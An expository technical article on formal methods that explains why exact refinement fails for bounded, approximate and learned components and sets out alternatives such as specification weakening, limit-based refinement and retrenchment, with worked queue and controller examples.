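# Retrenchment and approximate refinement for components that never fully meet their specification

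## Specifications, refinement, and the ways a component can miss

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system, one idealised and one closer to the real machine. When it holds, engineers can replace the idealised system with the realistic one without users being able to tell. The relation comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems mathematically and proves properties of them. Many useful components cannot satisfy it, because memory runs out, digital controllers round off, and a neural network that labels photographs gets some of them wrong. Since 1998 researchers have proposed weaker relations for such components, including retrenchment, which adds stated exceptions to refinement, and approximate refinement, which allows a measured distance between the two descriptions.

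A specification precisely describes the behaviour a component may show. It can leave choices open. For example, "return any item in the store" permits many outputs. The state of a system is everything it retains from one moment to the next. An operation is something a user can ask for, such as storing an item. A step is a single execution of an operation. It takes a before-state and an input and yields an after-state and an output. A run is a sequence of steps that begins in an initial state.

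### Matching the steps

Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, set out refinement between an abstract system (here the specification) and a concrete system (the more realistic one). Write u for an abstract state, i for an abstract input and o for an abstract output; v, j and p are the concrete counterparts, and a prime marks an after-state. The designer chooses a retrieve relation G, where G(u, v) means that the concrete state v represents the abstract state u. Two proof obligations, logical statements that the designer must prove, then define refinement. The first concerns initial states:

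InitC(v′) ⇒ ∃u′ ( InitA(u′) ∧ G(u′, v′) )

For every state in which the concrete system may start, there is a state in which the abstract system may start and which G pairs with it. The second concerns operations:

G(u, v) ∧ stepC(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃u′, i, o ( stepA(u, i, u′, o) ∧ G(u′, v′) ∧ i = j ∧ o = p )

Suppose G relates an abstract state to a concrete state, and the concrete system takes a step. The abstract system must then have a step of the same operation, with the same input and output, that ends in a state G relates to the new concrete state. Banach and colleagues let inputs and outputs differ in form while designers are still working out what the specification should be, but require them to be equal once users rely on it.

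Their running example is a store of numbers. The abstract system is a multiset, an unordered collection that may contain the same number several times. Its operation put adds a number, and get removes an arbitrary number and outputs it. The concrete system is a queue, where put appends to the back and get takes from the front. G says that queue and multiset contain the same numbers, each equally often. Both start empty, so the first obligation is met. The queue [4, 9] and the multiset {4, 9} illustrate the second. After put(7) they become [4, 9, 7] and {4, 9, 7}, and G still holds. A get on the queue must now output 4. The multiset could output any of the three numbers, and the obligation requires only that 4 be one of them. The reverse does not hold, because the multiset may output 7 first and the queue cannot. A concrete system may therefore have fewer choices than its specification, but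 not more.

The obligations cover single steps, but by induction they apply to whole runs. For any concrete run v₀, v₁, v₂, …, the initialisation obligation supplies an abstract initial state u₀ with G(u₀, v₀). If the abstract run has reached some uₙ with G(uₙ, vₙ), then the concrete step from vₙ to vₙ₊₁ satisfies the left-hand side of the operation obligation. There is therefore an abstract step from uₙ to some uₙ₊₁ with the same input and output, and G(uₙ₊₁, vₙ₊₁) holds, so the argument can be repeated for the next step. This builds an abstract run of the same length that matches the concrete one at every step. Such step-by-step matching is called a simulation, and this version, which works from the before-states onward, is forward simulation.

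Substitution is safe because users see only inputs and outputs, and the multiset could have produced any exchange a user has with the queue. If a designer has proved that the multiset never outputs a number nobody put in, the proof covers the queue too. *Derivation of Z Refinement Proof Rules* (Cooper, Stepney and Woodcock, 2002) uses this as the definition of refinement: one data type refines another if every result achievable with the first is an allowable result of the second. Under this definition, the step-by-step rules are a sufficient test but not a necessary one. Forward rules miss some refinements, and Cooper and colleagues had to develop backward rules when they specified an electronic purse.

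The two obligations are too weak on their own. Boiten, in *Introducing extra operations in refinement*, points out that a concrete system in which no operation can run passes the step-matching condition, since it has no steps to match. Several formalisms therefore add a condition, which Cooper and colleagues call applicability, that the concrete operation must be able to run wherever the abstract one can.

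### A queue that drops items

Suppose the queue has room for only ten numbers. In the simplest version, put becomes unavailable when the queue is full. The operation obligation still holds, because the capped queue has fewer steps than the unlimited one and each of them still has a match. Banach and colleagues, who do not require applicability, count this as a refinement. If applicability is required, the refinement fails, because the multiset can accept another number even when the queue is full.

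A user would probably prefer a put that always responds, so we can define put on a full queue to discard the new number and leave the queue unchanged. Suppose both systems hold ten numbers, G relates their states, and the user puts in an eleventh. The queue still holds ten, but the multiset's only possible step for this input leads to eleven. No abstract after-state satisfies G, so the refinement fails.

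Banach and colleagues try a looser relation in case G is too strict, but it also fails. It requires the queue and the multiset to have equal contents when the queue holds up to nine numbers, but at ten the queue's contents need only be included in the multiset's. The overflowing put satisfies this relation, but the next get violates it, because the queue drops to nine numbers, where equality is required again, while the multiset holds ten.

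If G is loosened further to require only inclusion at every length, the operation obligation holds. Discarded numbers stay in the multiset, and because its get may return any number it holds, no output of the queue contradicts the specification. But a user who puts in eleven numbers can get back only ten, which violates applicability. After eleven puts and ten gets, the multiset still holds one number, so its get can run, while the queue is empty and its get cannot. No other choice of G can repair this, because eleven puts and ten gets always leave exactly one number in the multiset. The queue that discards items therefore fails under refinement with applicability. Under step matching alone, it passes only if G no longer requires the two stores to have the same contents, which was the purpose of G.

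### Three kinds of miss

The capped queue fails when it holds ten numbers and someone calls put, because one number is then lost. Until then, every step matches one in the specification. Banach and Poppleton, in *Retrenchment* (1999), give an even more common case, ordinary arithmetic. Specifications use the infinite set of natural numbers, while machines store numbers only up to some limit. The two agree up to that limit, but beyond it the machine raises an exception where the specification has an answer. An engineer can name these boundary cases, and retrenchment, the subject of a later section, includes them in the proof obligation.

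A digital controller misses its specification in a different way. An engineer designs a controller for a physical process using a differential equation, which in Banach and colleagues' example is ẋ = Ax + Br, where x is the state, r is an external signal, and A and B are constants. The computer that runs the controller works in time steps of length T and replaces the equation with x(k+1) = (1 + TA)·x(k) + TB·r(k). If A = −1, there is no external signal, and the starting value is 1, then after a step of 0.1 seconds the exact solution is 0.9048 and the digital one is 0.9, a difference of about 0.005. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the difference is about 0.00005. The digital system is slightly off nearly everywhere, so the error cannot be confined to a special situation, but an engineer can calculate its size. Banach and colleagues therefore use a retrieve relation that requires only |x_C − x_D|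 ≤ ε, where x_C and x_D are the continuous and digital states and ε is the tolerance, the largest difference the engineer accepts. Even this can fail as a refinement, because two states that are ε apart at the start of a step may be slightly further apart at the end.

The third kind of miss is an error known only by its frequency. For example, a camera system that reads road signs misread 12 of 10,000 signs in a trial (an invented figure). Nobody can predict which signs it will misread next, and the errors are large, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

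A component can miss in the third way without any randomness in it. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same input every time, so the set of inputs on which it fails is definite. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that engineers still need probabilities for such a program because they do not know which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will come. If someone found a usable description of the failing set, the miss would become a boundary case like the full queue. Whether a miss is of the first kind or the third therefore depends partly on what people know about the component, and can change as they learn more.

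The second of Zhao's reasons brings in the operating distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use. (Reliability engineers say "operational profile".) Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let fail(x) be 1 if the component's response to x is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. The chance of failure on the next input is then

Σₓ fail(x) · P(x)

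Zhao gives this formula for dangerous failures of a safety function, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives the same quantity for image classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum. A failure probability, δ, is an upper bound on this quantity. The quantity depends on the user as much as on the component. Suppose the sign reader fails on 10 per cent of signs at night and 0.1 per cent by day. The chance of failure is about 0.6 per cent for a driver who meets 5 per cent of signs at night and about 5 per cent for one who meets half of them at night, although both cars run the same software.

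Refinement takes none of this into account. It fails whether the component is wrong on one input or a million, however rarely those inputs occur. In practice, faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average about once in 5,000 years of operation. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

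### Why learned components mostly miss by frequency

A learned component is a part of a system, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a written program. There is usually no specification to compare it with. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that applying formal methods to an animal classifier would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, make the same point about image-captioning software, where developers use machine learning because they have no specification.

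They compare the captions with tax software. A computed tax return is right or wrong, and a program that got it right for only 98 per cent of users would have a bug. Developers of a learned component expect some wrong answers from the start. The three write that developers would be happy with 30 per cent correct answers on some hard problems, while on others 99 per cent is acceptable but not great. They concede that the contrast is not entirely clean, since most specifications of ordinary software are informal prose or missing. But if a dispute arose over ordinary software, somebody could in principle supply a specification, whereas competent judges may disagree about whether a caption is correct.

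A learned component can still be forced into the scheme of refinement. Let the specification assign to each picture x the set Allowed(x) of labels that a competent judge would accept. A classifier f carries nothing over from one picture to the next, so states and G drop out and the operation obligation reduces to the condition that f(x) ∈ Allowed(x) for every x. This condition is well defined if the judges agree, but it is false for any realistic classifier. The failure also differs from the other two kinds of miss. Training produces a large array of numbers, with no line of code that shows where the bad cases begin, as the limit of ten does in the queue's code. A tolerance does not help much either, since "cat" is not a small distance from "dog". Even where the output is a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, the designer has no equation like the controller's from which to calculate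 the largest error.

The word "mostly" is needed because Bollig names some properties of networks that people can state exactly. These include robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not entirely change its classification, and fairness, which means that a network does not use sensitive attributes when it assigns credit or jobs. Such properties are hard to prove for networks with millions of parameters, and a robust classifier can still misclassify the original image. Engineers tend to write a different kind of specification for the task itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine learned parts with physical ones, recommends interface specifications that give probabilities or sets of possible values instead of true-or-false properties. It treats these specifications as a record of assumptions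 and intended behaviour, without a formal guarantee.

So, unlike the users of the queue, a team that builds a braking system around the sign reader cannot have a proof that every run of the component is a run of its specification. It has a component that will sometimes be wrong, a list of tests the component has passed and failed, and a guess about the roads it will be used on. That leaves the question of what anyone can promise about a component when refinement never holds.

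## The view that refinement should stay exact and the specification should change

One response to a component that cannot meet its specification is to keep the refinement relation unchanged and revise the specification until refinement holds. On this view, the original specification describes something nobody was going to build, and engineers should replace it with a statement of what they actually require. Banach and colleagues disagree. Drawing on private conversations and the reactions of anonymous referees, they report that many researchers deny that refinement is inadequate for real applications, while practitioners find the inadequacy obvious.

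The main reason to keep refinement exact is that exact refinement steps can be chained. Suppose a design B refines a specification A through a retrieve relation G₁, and code C refines B through G₂. Let a state w of C represent a state u of A whenever some state v of B satisfies both G₁(u, v) and G₂(v, w). Every step of C has a matching step of B, which has a matching step of A, with the same input and output throughout, so C refines A. A team can therefore go through ten designs on the way to the code and check each version only against the one before it. Proofs about the specification's inputs and outputs then cover the code as well. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, treat a specification as a kind of program statement, which a programmer turns into code by refinement. Retrenchment's inventors acknowledge in *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and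 colleagues, 2007) that it forfeits the typical guarantees of refinement.

Defenders of exact refinement can also argue that a specification which fails was often incomplete. Banach and colleagues use "contracted model" for the description that captures all the requirements and serves as the contract between specifier and implementer. They treat anything more abstract as a preliminary draft. Their multiset, unlike the queue, might leave one number inside for ever. If users need every number to come out eventually, the multiset was only a draft, even though the queue refines it. A defender of exact refinement can say the same about capacity. If the store will have ten places, users need to know that, so a specification without the limit leaves out a requirement.

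A short repair is to make the new specification a multiset of at most ten numbers, whose put adds a number if there is room and otherwise changes nothing. The queue that discards items now refines this specification under the original G, which requires equal contents. When an eleventh number arrives, both stores stay at ten. After ten gets both are empty, so the multiset no longer allows a get that the queue cannot perform.

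### Writing the tolerance into the specification

The same move works for small errors. Suppose the specification demands the output f(x) for every input x, and a program g computes something slightly different. Replace the specification by one that allows a band of outputs:

Allowed(x) = { y : |y − f(x)| ≤ ε }

A specification that allows any result within ε of f(x) is still an ordinary specification, because specifications may leave choices open. For a program that computes g and retains nothing between calls, the refinement obligation becomes |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x. If f is the square root and ε is 0.001, the specification allows any result from about 1.4132 to 1.4152 for the input 2, and a program that returns 1.414 is correct without qualification. Approximate refinement, including the conf(ε) relation of a later section, keeps f as the specification and instead puts ε into the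 comparison between program and specification. When ε is in the specification, the allowed range stays centred on f however many refinements follow, so errors cannot add up from one design to the next.

Systems with states need more care, because an error in one step carries over into the next. Take the digital controller from the previous section, with A = −1, no external signal and time steps of 0.1 seconds. Let the specification keep the exact solution x_C as its state and output any number within 0.05 of it. The digital controller has the state x_D, which it also outputs, and both systems start at the same value between −1 and 1. Choose the retrieve relation |x_C| ≤ 1 and |x_C − x_D| ≤ 0.05. One step multiplies x_C by about 0.9048 and x_D by 0.9, so the new difference is

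0.9048·x_C − 0.9·x_D = 0.9·(x_C − x_D) + 0.0048·x_C

Its size is at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.0048 = 0.0498, which is within 0.05. The new x_C also stays between −1 and 1, so the retrieve relation holds again and the controller refines the new specification for runs of any length. This works because the process shrinks old errors by a tenth at each step. With A = 1 the errors would grow without limit, and no fixed ε would bound them. Writing a tolerance into the specification therefore still requires finding one that holds.

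### Other ways to stay inside refinement

Restricting when an operation may run can also weaken a specification. *Formal Program Development with Approximations* (Boiten and Derrick, 2005) takes as standard a version of refinement in which an operation has a precondition, and a user who calls it outside the precondition may get any result. If put has the precondition "the store holds fewer than ten numbers", the discarding queue refines the specification whatever it does with the eleventh number, but the caller now has to avoid overfilling the store.

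Conditional refinement leaves the multiset unchanged and restricts the comparison. For put, the designer adds "the queue holds at most nine numbers" next to G on the left-hand side of the operation obligation. Banach and colleagues, who take conditional refinement from Broy and Stølen, point out that the obligation then holds but no longer describes what the queue does when it is full.

Rely/guarantee conditions come from Jones's method for programs that interfere with one another. The rely condition is what a component may assume about its surroundings, and the guarantee is what it must do in return. Retrenchment also attaches two conditions to each operation, but Banach and colleagues note that it joins the second condition to the normal result with "or", where rely/guarantee uses "and". A retrenched operation can therefore meet the second condition instead of producing the normal result,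 while a rely/guarantee component must do both.

Sometimes only the form of the inputs and outputs prevents a component from refining its specification. The B method, which railway companies have used to develop safety-critical software, requires a refinement to keep each operation's name, parameters and results. Déharbe, Gomes and Moreira (2009), in *Refining interfaces*, had this problem with a counter on a smart card. The program outside the card used 32-bit integers, which the card did not support, so the card's software represented each one as a pair of short integers (hi, lo) standing for hi × 65536 + lo. For example, 70,000 becomes (1, 4464). They wrote an adapter that keeps the original interface. It converts the parameter into a pair, calls the card's operation, and converts the result back. They proved with an existing B tool that this is an ordinary refinement.

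The proof requires the two conversions to be exact inverses and to preserve the initial states, the permitted inputs and the steps, so the adapter can re-encode information but cannot lose any. A card that kept only one short integer per number would have no such conversion, and its designers would face the same problem as with the full queue.

Neilson's thesis deals with that problem directly. Neilson (1990), in *From Z to C*, developed what Banach and colleagues describe as "acceptably inadequate designs", starting from the observation that infinite stores and unbounded numbers are usually convenient limits of finite ones. Boiten and Derrick give his definition. Write A ⊑ B for "B refines A", and let c₁, …, cₙ be resource limits that appear in B but not in A, such as the capacity of a queue. Then

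A ⊑∞ B ⇔ ∃ c₁, …, cₙ • lim (c₁, …, cₙ → ∞) (A ⊑ B)

The finite design is acceptable if it refines the ideal in the limit, as its resources grow. For every finite run of the queue, there is a capacity large enough to avoid dropping anything, but no single capacity is large enough for every run. The order of the quantifiers "for every run" and "there is a capacity" therefore matters. Banach and colleagues likewise say that swapping two quantifiers leads from the idealised notion of refinement to the finite one.

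Boiten and Derrick object that Neilson's unspecified constants hide the point at which correctness is lost. In their method, the developer replaces the ideal specification with a sequence of finite ones that has the ideal as its limit. An unlimited buffer becomes the sequence of buffers of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. The developer refines every member in the same way and, as late as possible, picks one, say size 256. They call this last step a compromise. It is the only step that generally breaks correctness, so the reader of the development record can see exactly where that happened. The break can be mild. A user needs 514 operations to expose the limit of the 256-place buffer (257 insertions, 256 successful removals and one failed removal).

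Their main complaint about retrenchment is therefore that it "encourages inexact development steps throughout, rather than localising them". They add that its extra conditions refer to the internals of a design and are hard to relate to what a user sees. Déharbe and colleagues similarly suggest that retrenchment may be too flexible, because it permits implementations that do not conform to the original specification.

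Boiten and Derrick show with a counterexample, however, that keeping the inexactness in one place is hard. Every member of a sequence has the same operation, which may raise a number by 0, 1 or 2. A developer could refine it to always add 2 in the even-numbered members and 0 in the odd-numbered ones. Each refinement is correct on its own, since it only removes choices, but the new sequence alternates forever and has no limit. Developers must therefore settle open choices the same way throughout the sequence, and Boiten and Derrick leave part of the problem of ensuring this to future work.

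### When the specification cannot easily change

Many objections to rewriting specifications concern engineering projects more than logic. Banach and colleagues note that a customer may forbid changes because the document is also used for certification and validation, and that changing it may cost more than working around the problem. Developers may also discover the failure in the last proof before a deadline. Déharbe and colleagues, who criticize retrenchment and defend exact refinement, also reject changing the abstract specification to make a refinement work, because this makes the specification less reusable and forces developers to verify it again.

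Another objection is that different machines may need different rewrites. Banach and colleagues ask what single specification could suit two versions of the store, one with room for 10 numbers and one for 20. Both versions refine a specification in which put always accepts a number while the store holds fewer than ten, and may either accept or refuse it from ten onwards. But this specification promises customers who buy the larger store only ten places, and a later machine with room for five would require another rewrite. The objection therefore stands if it is read as Banach and colleagues state it, since they claim only that there may be no model that caters "adequately" for all the platforms.

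Length is the more technical problem. Banach and colleagues consider arithmetic on n quantities, each of which may or may not exceed what the machine can store. Everything fits in one case, which is the one that interests the reader. Something does not fit in about 2ⁿ − 1 others, which is 7 cases for three quantities and 1,023 for ten. In large systems, the specification may end up as little more than the code in another language. But the number of cases matters only if they need different responses. If the system reports the same error whenever anything is too large, one line of the specification covers them all.

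The obvious reply is that a long specification is better than an untrue one. Someone who reads that the store accepts any number of items may build a payroll system on it and lose the eleventh employee's record. If a certificate cannot change and the component does not meet it, the certificate is wrong, and weakening the relation between the two documents does not correct it. Banach and colleagues grant that a specification as complex as the code does no intrinsic harm, because a second description of a system is always useful. However, insisting on exact refinement can make specifications less complete. The developers of the Mondex electronic purse, for instance, left some aspects of the system out of their formal models because they wanted a refinement.

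Stating the real requirement can also be difficult at the start of a project. Boiten and Derrick give the example of a garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. "Frees every unused cell at once" is unrealistic, but "periodically frees some unused cells" is so weak that a program that frees zero cells once a year satisfies it. Developers could specify exact figures instead, but they may not learn which figures are sensible until much later. The advice to state the real requirement therefore suits the final contract better than the first draft.

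### Components known by their failure rate

The rewriting strategy has a different problem with the sign reader, which misread 12 of 10,000 signs. A single misread stop sign breaks the refinement. The designer could add "speed limit" to the labels allowed for stop signs, but an ordinary specification doesn't limit how often each allowed label is given, so a reader that misread every stop sign as a speed limit would also pass.

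A specification with a memory could instead count the errors and require at most 20 misreadings in any 10,000 consecutive signs. This condition is exact and involves no probability, but it still applies to every possible run. If the software always misreads one particular image, a run that presents this image 21 times within 10,000 consecutive signs violates the condition. The designer could add a rely condition that such runs do not occur, but would have to know which images the software misreads, or simply assume that they are rare.

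The designer wants to specify that a sign drawn from the operating distribution is misread with a probability of at most, say, 0.2 per cent. An ordinary specification cannot express this because it only divides behaviour into allowed and forbidden. A formalism whose specifications contain probabilities can express it, and a component can then satisfy the specification exactly for a given operating distribution.

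## The view that exceptions should be written into the relation: retrenchment

Retrenchment leaves the specification and the component as they are and changes the relation between them. Banach and Poppleton's *Retrenchment: An Engineering Variation on Refinement* introduced it in April 1998 at a conference on the B method in Montpellier. Until then, a developer following the rules of refinement had to rewrite the ideal model or leave the step to the realistic model unproved if the realistic model did something the ideal one could not. Banach and Poppleton wanted to keep both models and still prove something about how they differ. According to Déharbe and colleagues, retrenchment in B allows an operation to have a stronger precondition than its specification, promise less about the result, or change its interface, and it allows information to move between the state and the inputs or outputs.

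The new relation had to be loose enough to cover cases like the full queue but similar enough to refinement that developers could use both in one project. Banach and colleagues therefore modified the proof obligations of refinement. In refinement, the designer's main choice is the retrieve relation G. Retrenchment adds a within relation P, which limits the comparison to certain states and inputs, and a concession C, which describes what holds when a step does not restore G.

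*Mechanized Support for Retrenchment*, by Fraser and Banach, compares two machines that add natural numbers, one of which can only handle numbers up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 65,535 and a user enters 40,000 + 30,000. The ideal machine outputs 70,000 and the limited one reports an error. A designer can put "the sum is at most 65,535" into P, so that the comparison covers only sums that fit. Or the designer can put "the sum is above 65,535 and the output is an error report" into C, so that the comparison also covers larger sums and the retrenchment shows readers what happens to them.

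### The obligation, term by term

The obligation for initial states is the same as in refinement. For each operation that the two systems share, the designer chooses a P, a C and an output relation O, which relates the two outputs after a normal step, and then proves

G(u, v) ∧ P(i, j, u, v) ∧ stepC(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃u′, o ( stepA(u, i, u′, o) ∧ ( (G(u′, v′) ∧ O(o, p)) ∨ C(u′, v′, o, p; i, j, u, v) ) )

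As before, u, i and o are the abstract state, input and output; v, j and p are their concrete counterparts; and a prime marks an after-state.

The left-hand side lists what the designer may assume. As in refinement, G relates the two states before the step. P(i, j, u, v) means that the two inputs correspond and that the designer wants to compare the systems in this situation. Often P is i = j, but it can describe a change of format. For the smart card that represented a 32-bit integer as two short ones, P would be i = hi × 65536 + lo. If the card kept only lo, P could be i = lo, which would exclude integers above 65,535 from the comparison. The last assumption is that the concrete system takes a step.

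The right-hand side requires the abstract system to have a step of the same operation from u with input i. Either the result must be normal, meaning that G relates the after-states and O relates the outputs, or C must hold. C may refer to the before-states and inputs as well as to the results, so a concession can describe when an exception occurs and what it does. *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (2010) presents the changeable interface as what makes retrenchment more liberal than traditional refinement. Banach and colleagues instead regard the "or C" as the feature that most distinguishes retrenchment from earlier extensions of refinement.

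Retrenchment also changes how the abstract input i is quantified. In refinement, i comes after the ∃, so the designer may pick any abstract input that makes the proof work. In retrenchment, P determines which abstract inputs correspond to j, and the proof has to succeed for each of them.

Refinement is a special case. Let P be i = j, let O be o = p, and let C be false. Since "X or false" is the same as X, the obligation becomes

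G(u, v) ∧ i = j ∧ stepC(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃u′, o ( stepA(u, i, u′, o) ∧ G(u′, v′) ∧ o = p )

If both systems have the same operations, this is the refinement obligation with identical inputs and outputs. Setting C to false does not by itself give this obligation. If P excludes some states, the result is the conditional refinement of the previous section, and if O accepts unequal outputs, users may notice the replacement.

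Conversely, every refinement can serve as a retrenchment. A valid retrenchment stays valid if the designer strengthens P, which leaves fewer cases to prove, or weakens O or C, which leaves less to prove in each case. So if two valid retrenchments relate the same systems with the same G, the one with the weaker P and the stronger O and C gives a stronger guarantee.

Retrenchment has a weaker theoretical basis than refinement, whose obligations follow from the idea that no user should notice when the concrete system replaces the abstract one. Banach and colleagues have no corresponding idea from which to derive the retrenchment obligation. They define retrenchment by the obligation itself, defend its form with practical arguments, and call the design "ultimately heuristic". Retrenchment is meant to help engineers understand the concrete system by comparing it with the abstract one. A valid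 retrenchment does not entitle anyone to swap the systems without telling the users.

### Why the obligation starts from concrete steps

Banach and colleagues also considered the reverse form, in which every abstract step needs a concrete partner. They rejected it partly because the designer would have to deal with every abstract step, including many unrelated to the real machine. In the digital controller, for example, the abstract system is a differential equation, and much of what it allows may be irrelevant to the computer. The reverse form would also let the designer ignore some concrete steps, although the concrete system is the one people will use. It resembles refinement in the opposite direction, which is no better suited to moving from continuous to digital models. The form they chose has the further advantage of reducing to ordinary refinement when there are no exceptions.

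Because the obligation covers concrete steps, the designer must exclude each one with P, describe it as an exception in C, or treat it as normal. Banach and colleagues describe retrenchment as "like refinement except round the edges" and expect that in realistic cases large parts of the system will need no exclusion or concession.

The operation obligation does not cover steps that P excludes, steps from concrete states that G pairs with no abstract state, or operations that exist only in the concrete system. It also does not cover abstract steps without a concrete partner, so a concrete system that can do nothing satisfies the obligation, as it does in refinement without applicability.

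When a development does require applicability, Banach and colleagues say that G and P together must imply that the operation can run in both systems. If a concrete operation can never run, its P must therefore be false wherever G holds, which makes the gap visible in the retrenchment. More generally, they warn developers to watch what falls outside the obligation as carefully as what falls within it.

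### The queue with overflow and underflow states

The queue in the earlier sections silently discarded the eleventh number. Banach and colleagues retrench a version that warns its users. It has two extra states, Oflow for overflow and Uflow for underflow, and an extra operation, reset.

| Operation | State before | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| put(n) | 0 to 9 numbers | none | the queue with n at the back |
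| put(n) | 10 numbers | FULL | Oflow |
| get | 1 to 10 numbers | the front number | the rest of the queue |
| get | empty | EMPTY | Uflow |
| reset | Oflow or Uflow | OK | empty |

The abstract system is still the unlimited multiset, and G still requires equal contents. G pairs neither Oflow nor Uflow with any multiset. For put, the relations are

P: i = j ∧ v ∉ {Oflow, Uflow}

C: p = FULL ∧ v′ = Oflow ∧ length(v) = 10 ∧ u′ = u + {i}

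A successful put has no output in either system, so O can be set to true. G already rules out Oflow and Uflow, so the second clause of P is redundant, but Banach and colleagues keep it to give the reader more information about the design.

If the queue holds at most nine numbers, put adds the same number to both stores and G holds again. Suppose instead that the queue is [1, 2, …, 10], the multiset is {1, 2, …, 10}, and the user calls put(11). The queue's only step outputs FULL and leads to Oflow. The multiset's only step with this input leads to {1, 2, …, 11}. G does not relate these after-states, so the obligation holds only if C does. The output is FULL, the queue's new state is Oflow, its old length was ten, and the multiset has gained 11, so all four clauses of C are true. The obligation therefore holds for this step, where refinement failed.

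Banach and colleagues say that a designer could drop some of these clauses without making the obligation false, but each one rules something out. For example, the clause length(v) = 10 lets the designer infer that put behaves normally whenever there is room. Without it, the same retrenchment would also be valid for a queue that overflowed after three numbers.

Under the concession, the multiset now holds eleven numbers, while the queue is in the state Oflow, which holds none. The only way out of Oflow is reset, which leads to an empty queue. A user who adds one number too many therefore also loses the ten stored numbers, which is worse than what the silent queue did. To see this, a reader of C has to know what Oflow means and what reset does. The obligation does not cover reset, because the multiset has no such operation.

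For get, the relations are

P: v ∉ {Oflow, Uflow} ∧ length(v) ≠ 0

O: o = p

C: false

If the queue is [4, 9], get outputs 4 and leaves [9]. The multiset can do the same, so the step is normal. If the queue is empty, get outputs EMPTY, but the empty multiset has no get step. The right-hand side of the obligation requires an abstract step whether or not C holds, so even the concession C = true cannot help. The designer's only option is to exclude the empty queue through P. As a result, the retrenchment does not describe the EMPTY warning, although users would probably want to know about it.

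The designer could treat the full queue the same way by adding length(v) ≤ 9 to the P of put and setting its C to false, which again gives conditional refinement. A designer can thus choose between exclusion and concession only where both systems can take a step.

Retrenchment can also handle the store that comes in two sizes, with room for 10 or 20 numbers. Both versions keep the unlimited multiset as their specification, and the larger one has length(v) = 20 in its concession. But after an overflow G no longer holds, so the obligation does not cover the next step, and the usual proof that whole runs match no longer works.

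### Primitive, output and sharp retrenchment

The simplest form, primitive retrenchment, has no output relation. Its right-hand side requires an abstract step with G(u′, v′) ∨ C, so it misses some faults. Suppose a faulty queue holds [4, 9], and get removes the 4 but outputs 9. The specification can remove and output the 4 from the multiset {4, 9}, leaving {9}. G relates {9} to [9], so the step passes even though the specification outputs 4 and the queue outputs 9.

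Banach and colleagues suggest recording the equality o = p in C, since both sides of an "or" can be true at once. They also give a longer concession that, in their view, makes the primitive form essentially as expressive as the one with O. But the proof needs only one side to be true, and G(u′, v′) already holds in the faulty queue, so nothing in C can make the step fail. Output retrenchment, the form used in this section so far, requires G(u′, v′) and O together. The multiset cannot output 9 and be left with {9}, so the proof fails, as it should. Banach and colleagues recommend the output form as more convenient when a designer wants to separate normal steps from exceptions, and as useful for software tools. Its ability to catch the faulty queue is a stronger reason to prefer it.

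Sharp retrenchment adds a condition V that must hold in every case the obligation covers, whether the step is normal or exceptional. In its output form, the part of the obligation after stepA becomes

((G(u′, v′) ∧ O) ∨ C) ∧ V

For put, V could be "p = FULL exactly when length(v) = 10". Suppose a queue correctly stores its sixth number but also reports FULL. With O set to true, output retrenchment accepts this step because the contents still match. Sharp retrenchment rejects it because V is false. A designer can therefore use V for requirements that should hold even in an exception, such as a correct warning.

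Developers who combine several retrenchments must also combine the extra relations. *Composition Mechanisms for Retrenchment*, by Banach, Jeske and Poppleton, gives rules for doing this. *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* states that retrenchment has no special means of dealing with timing, although its supporters have recommended it for real-time systems.

### The objection that anything retrenches anything

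Critics can object that retrenchment is too easy to prove. If P is false, the left-hand side of the obligation is never true and there is nothing to prove. If C is true, the designer only has to show that the abstract system has some step for the given input. Banach and colleagues call both trivial retrenchments.

They also give a recipe for relating almost any two systems, which they call the default retrenchment. The designer starts with any G that meets the obligation for initial states and with any P and O, and then replaces P and adds a concession as follows:

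P_def: G(u, v) ∧ P ∧ both systems have a step from here

C_def: G(u, v) ∧ P ∧ stepA(u, i, u′, o) ∧ stepC(v, j, v′, p) ∧ ¬(G(u′, v′) ∧ O)

C_def amounts to "both systems took a step and the result was not normal". To prove the obligation, we take the step that P_def guarantees the abstract system has. The obligation holds if the result is normal, and it also holds if the result is not normal, because C_def is then true by definition. The proof uses no fact about what either system does.

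For example, a store whose put discards the new number is useless, since it is always empty and its get can never run. It is still a valid retrenchment of the multiset when G is equal contents. After put(7), the multiset is {7} and the store is empty. This result is not normal, so C_def holds. For get, P_def is false because the store has no get step.

However, the useless store does not satisfy the relations that Banach and colleagues wrote for the queue, because their concession for put requires a FULL warning and a queue of ten numbers, and the store gives no warning and holds nothing. So the objection is right that stating only that one system retrenches another gives almost no information. But a statement that also specifies a particular G, P, O and C can be false, and a designer can fail to prove it.

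Banach and colleagues accept that retrenchment can relate more or less any pair of systems. They compare it to natural language, which is useful even though people can talk nonsense in it. Their main reply is that developers should use retrenchment only as a "glass box" activity, in which all interested parties can inspect the details. Developers must validate each retrenchment in the context of its application, at a minimum by examining which states, inputs and outputs each relation covers. Otherwise, Banach and colleagues warn, the freedom to change the model is as likely to harm a project as to help it.

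They also argue that an extreme retrenchment is visibly extreme, because anyone can read its P and C, and that it still carries a proof obligation, which provides some scrutiny. They contrast this with an earlier proposal called evolution, which accepts a development step if the old conditions are equivalent to parts of the new ones. Since P is logically equivalent to (P ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ ¬Q) for any Q, a developer can find any condition inside any other, and the result does not show how much has changed.

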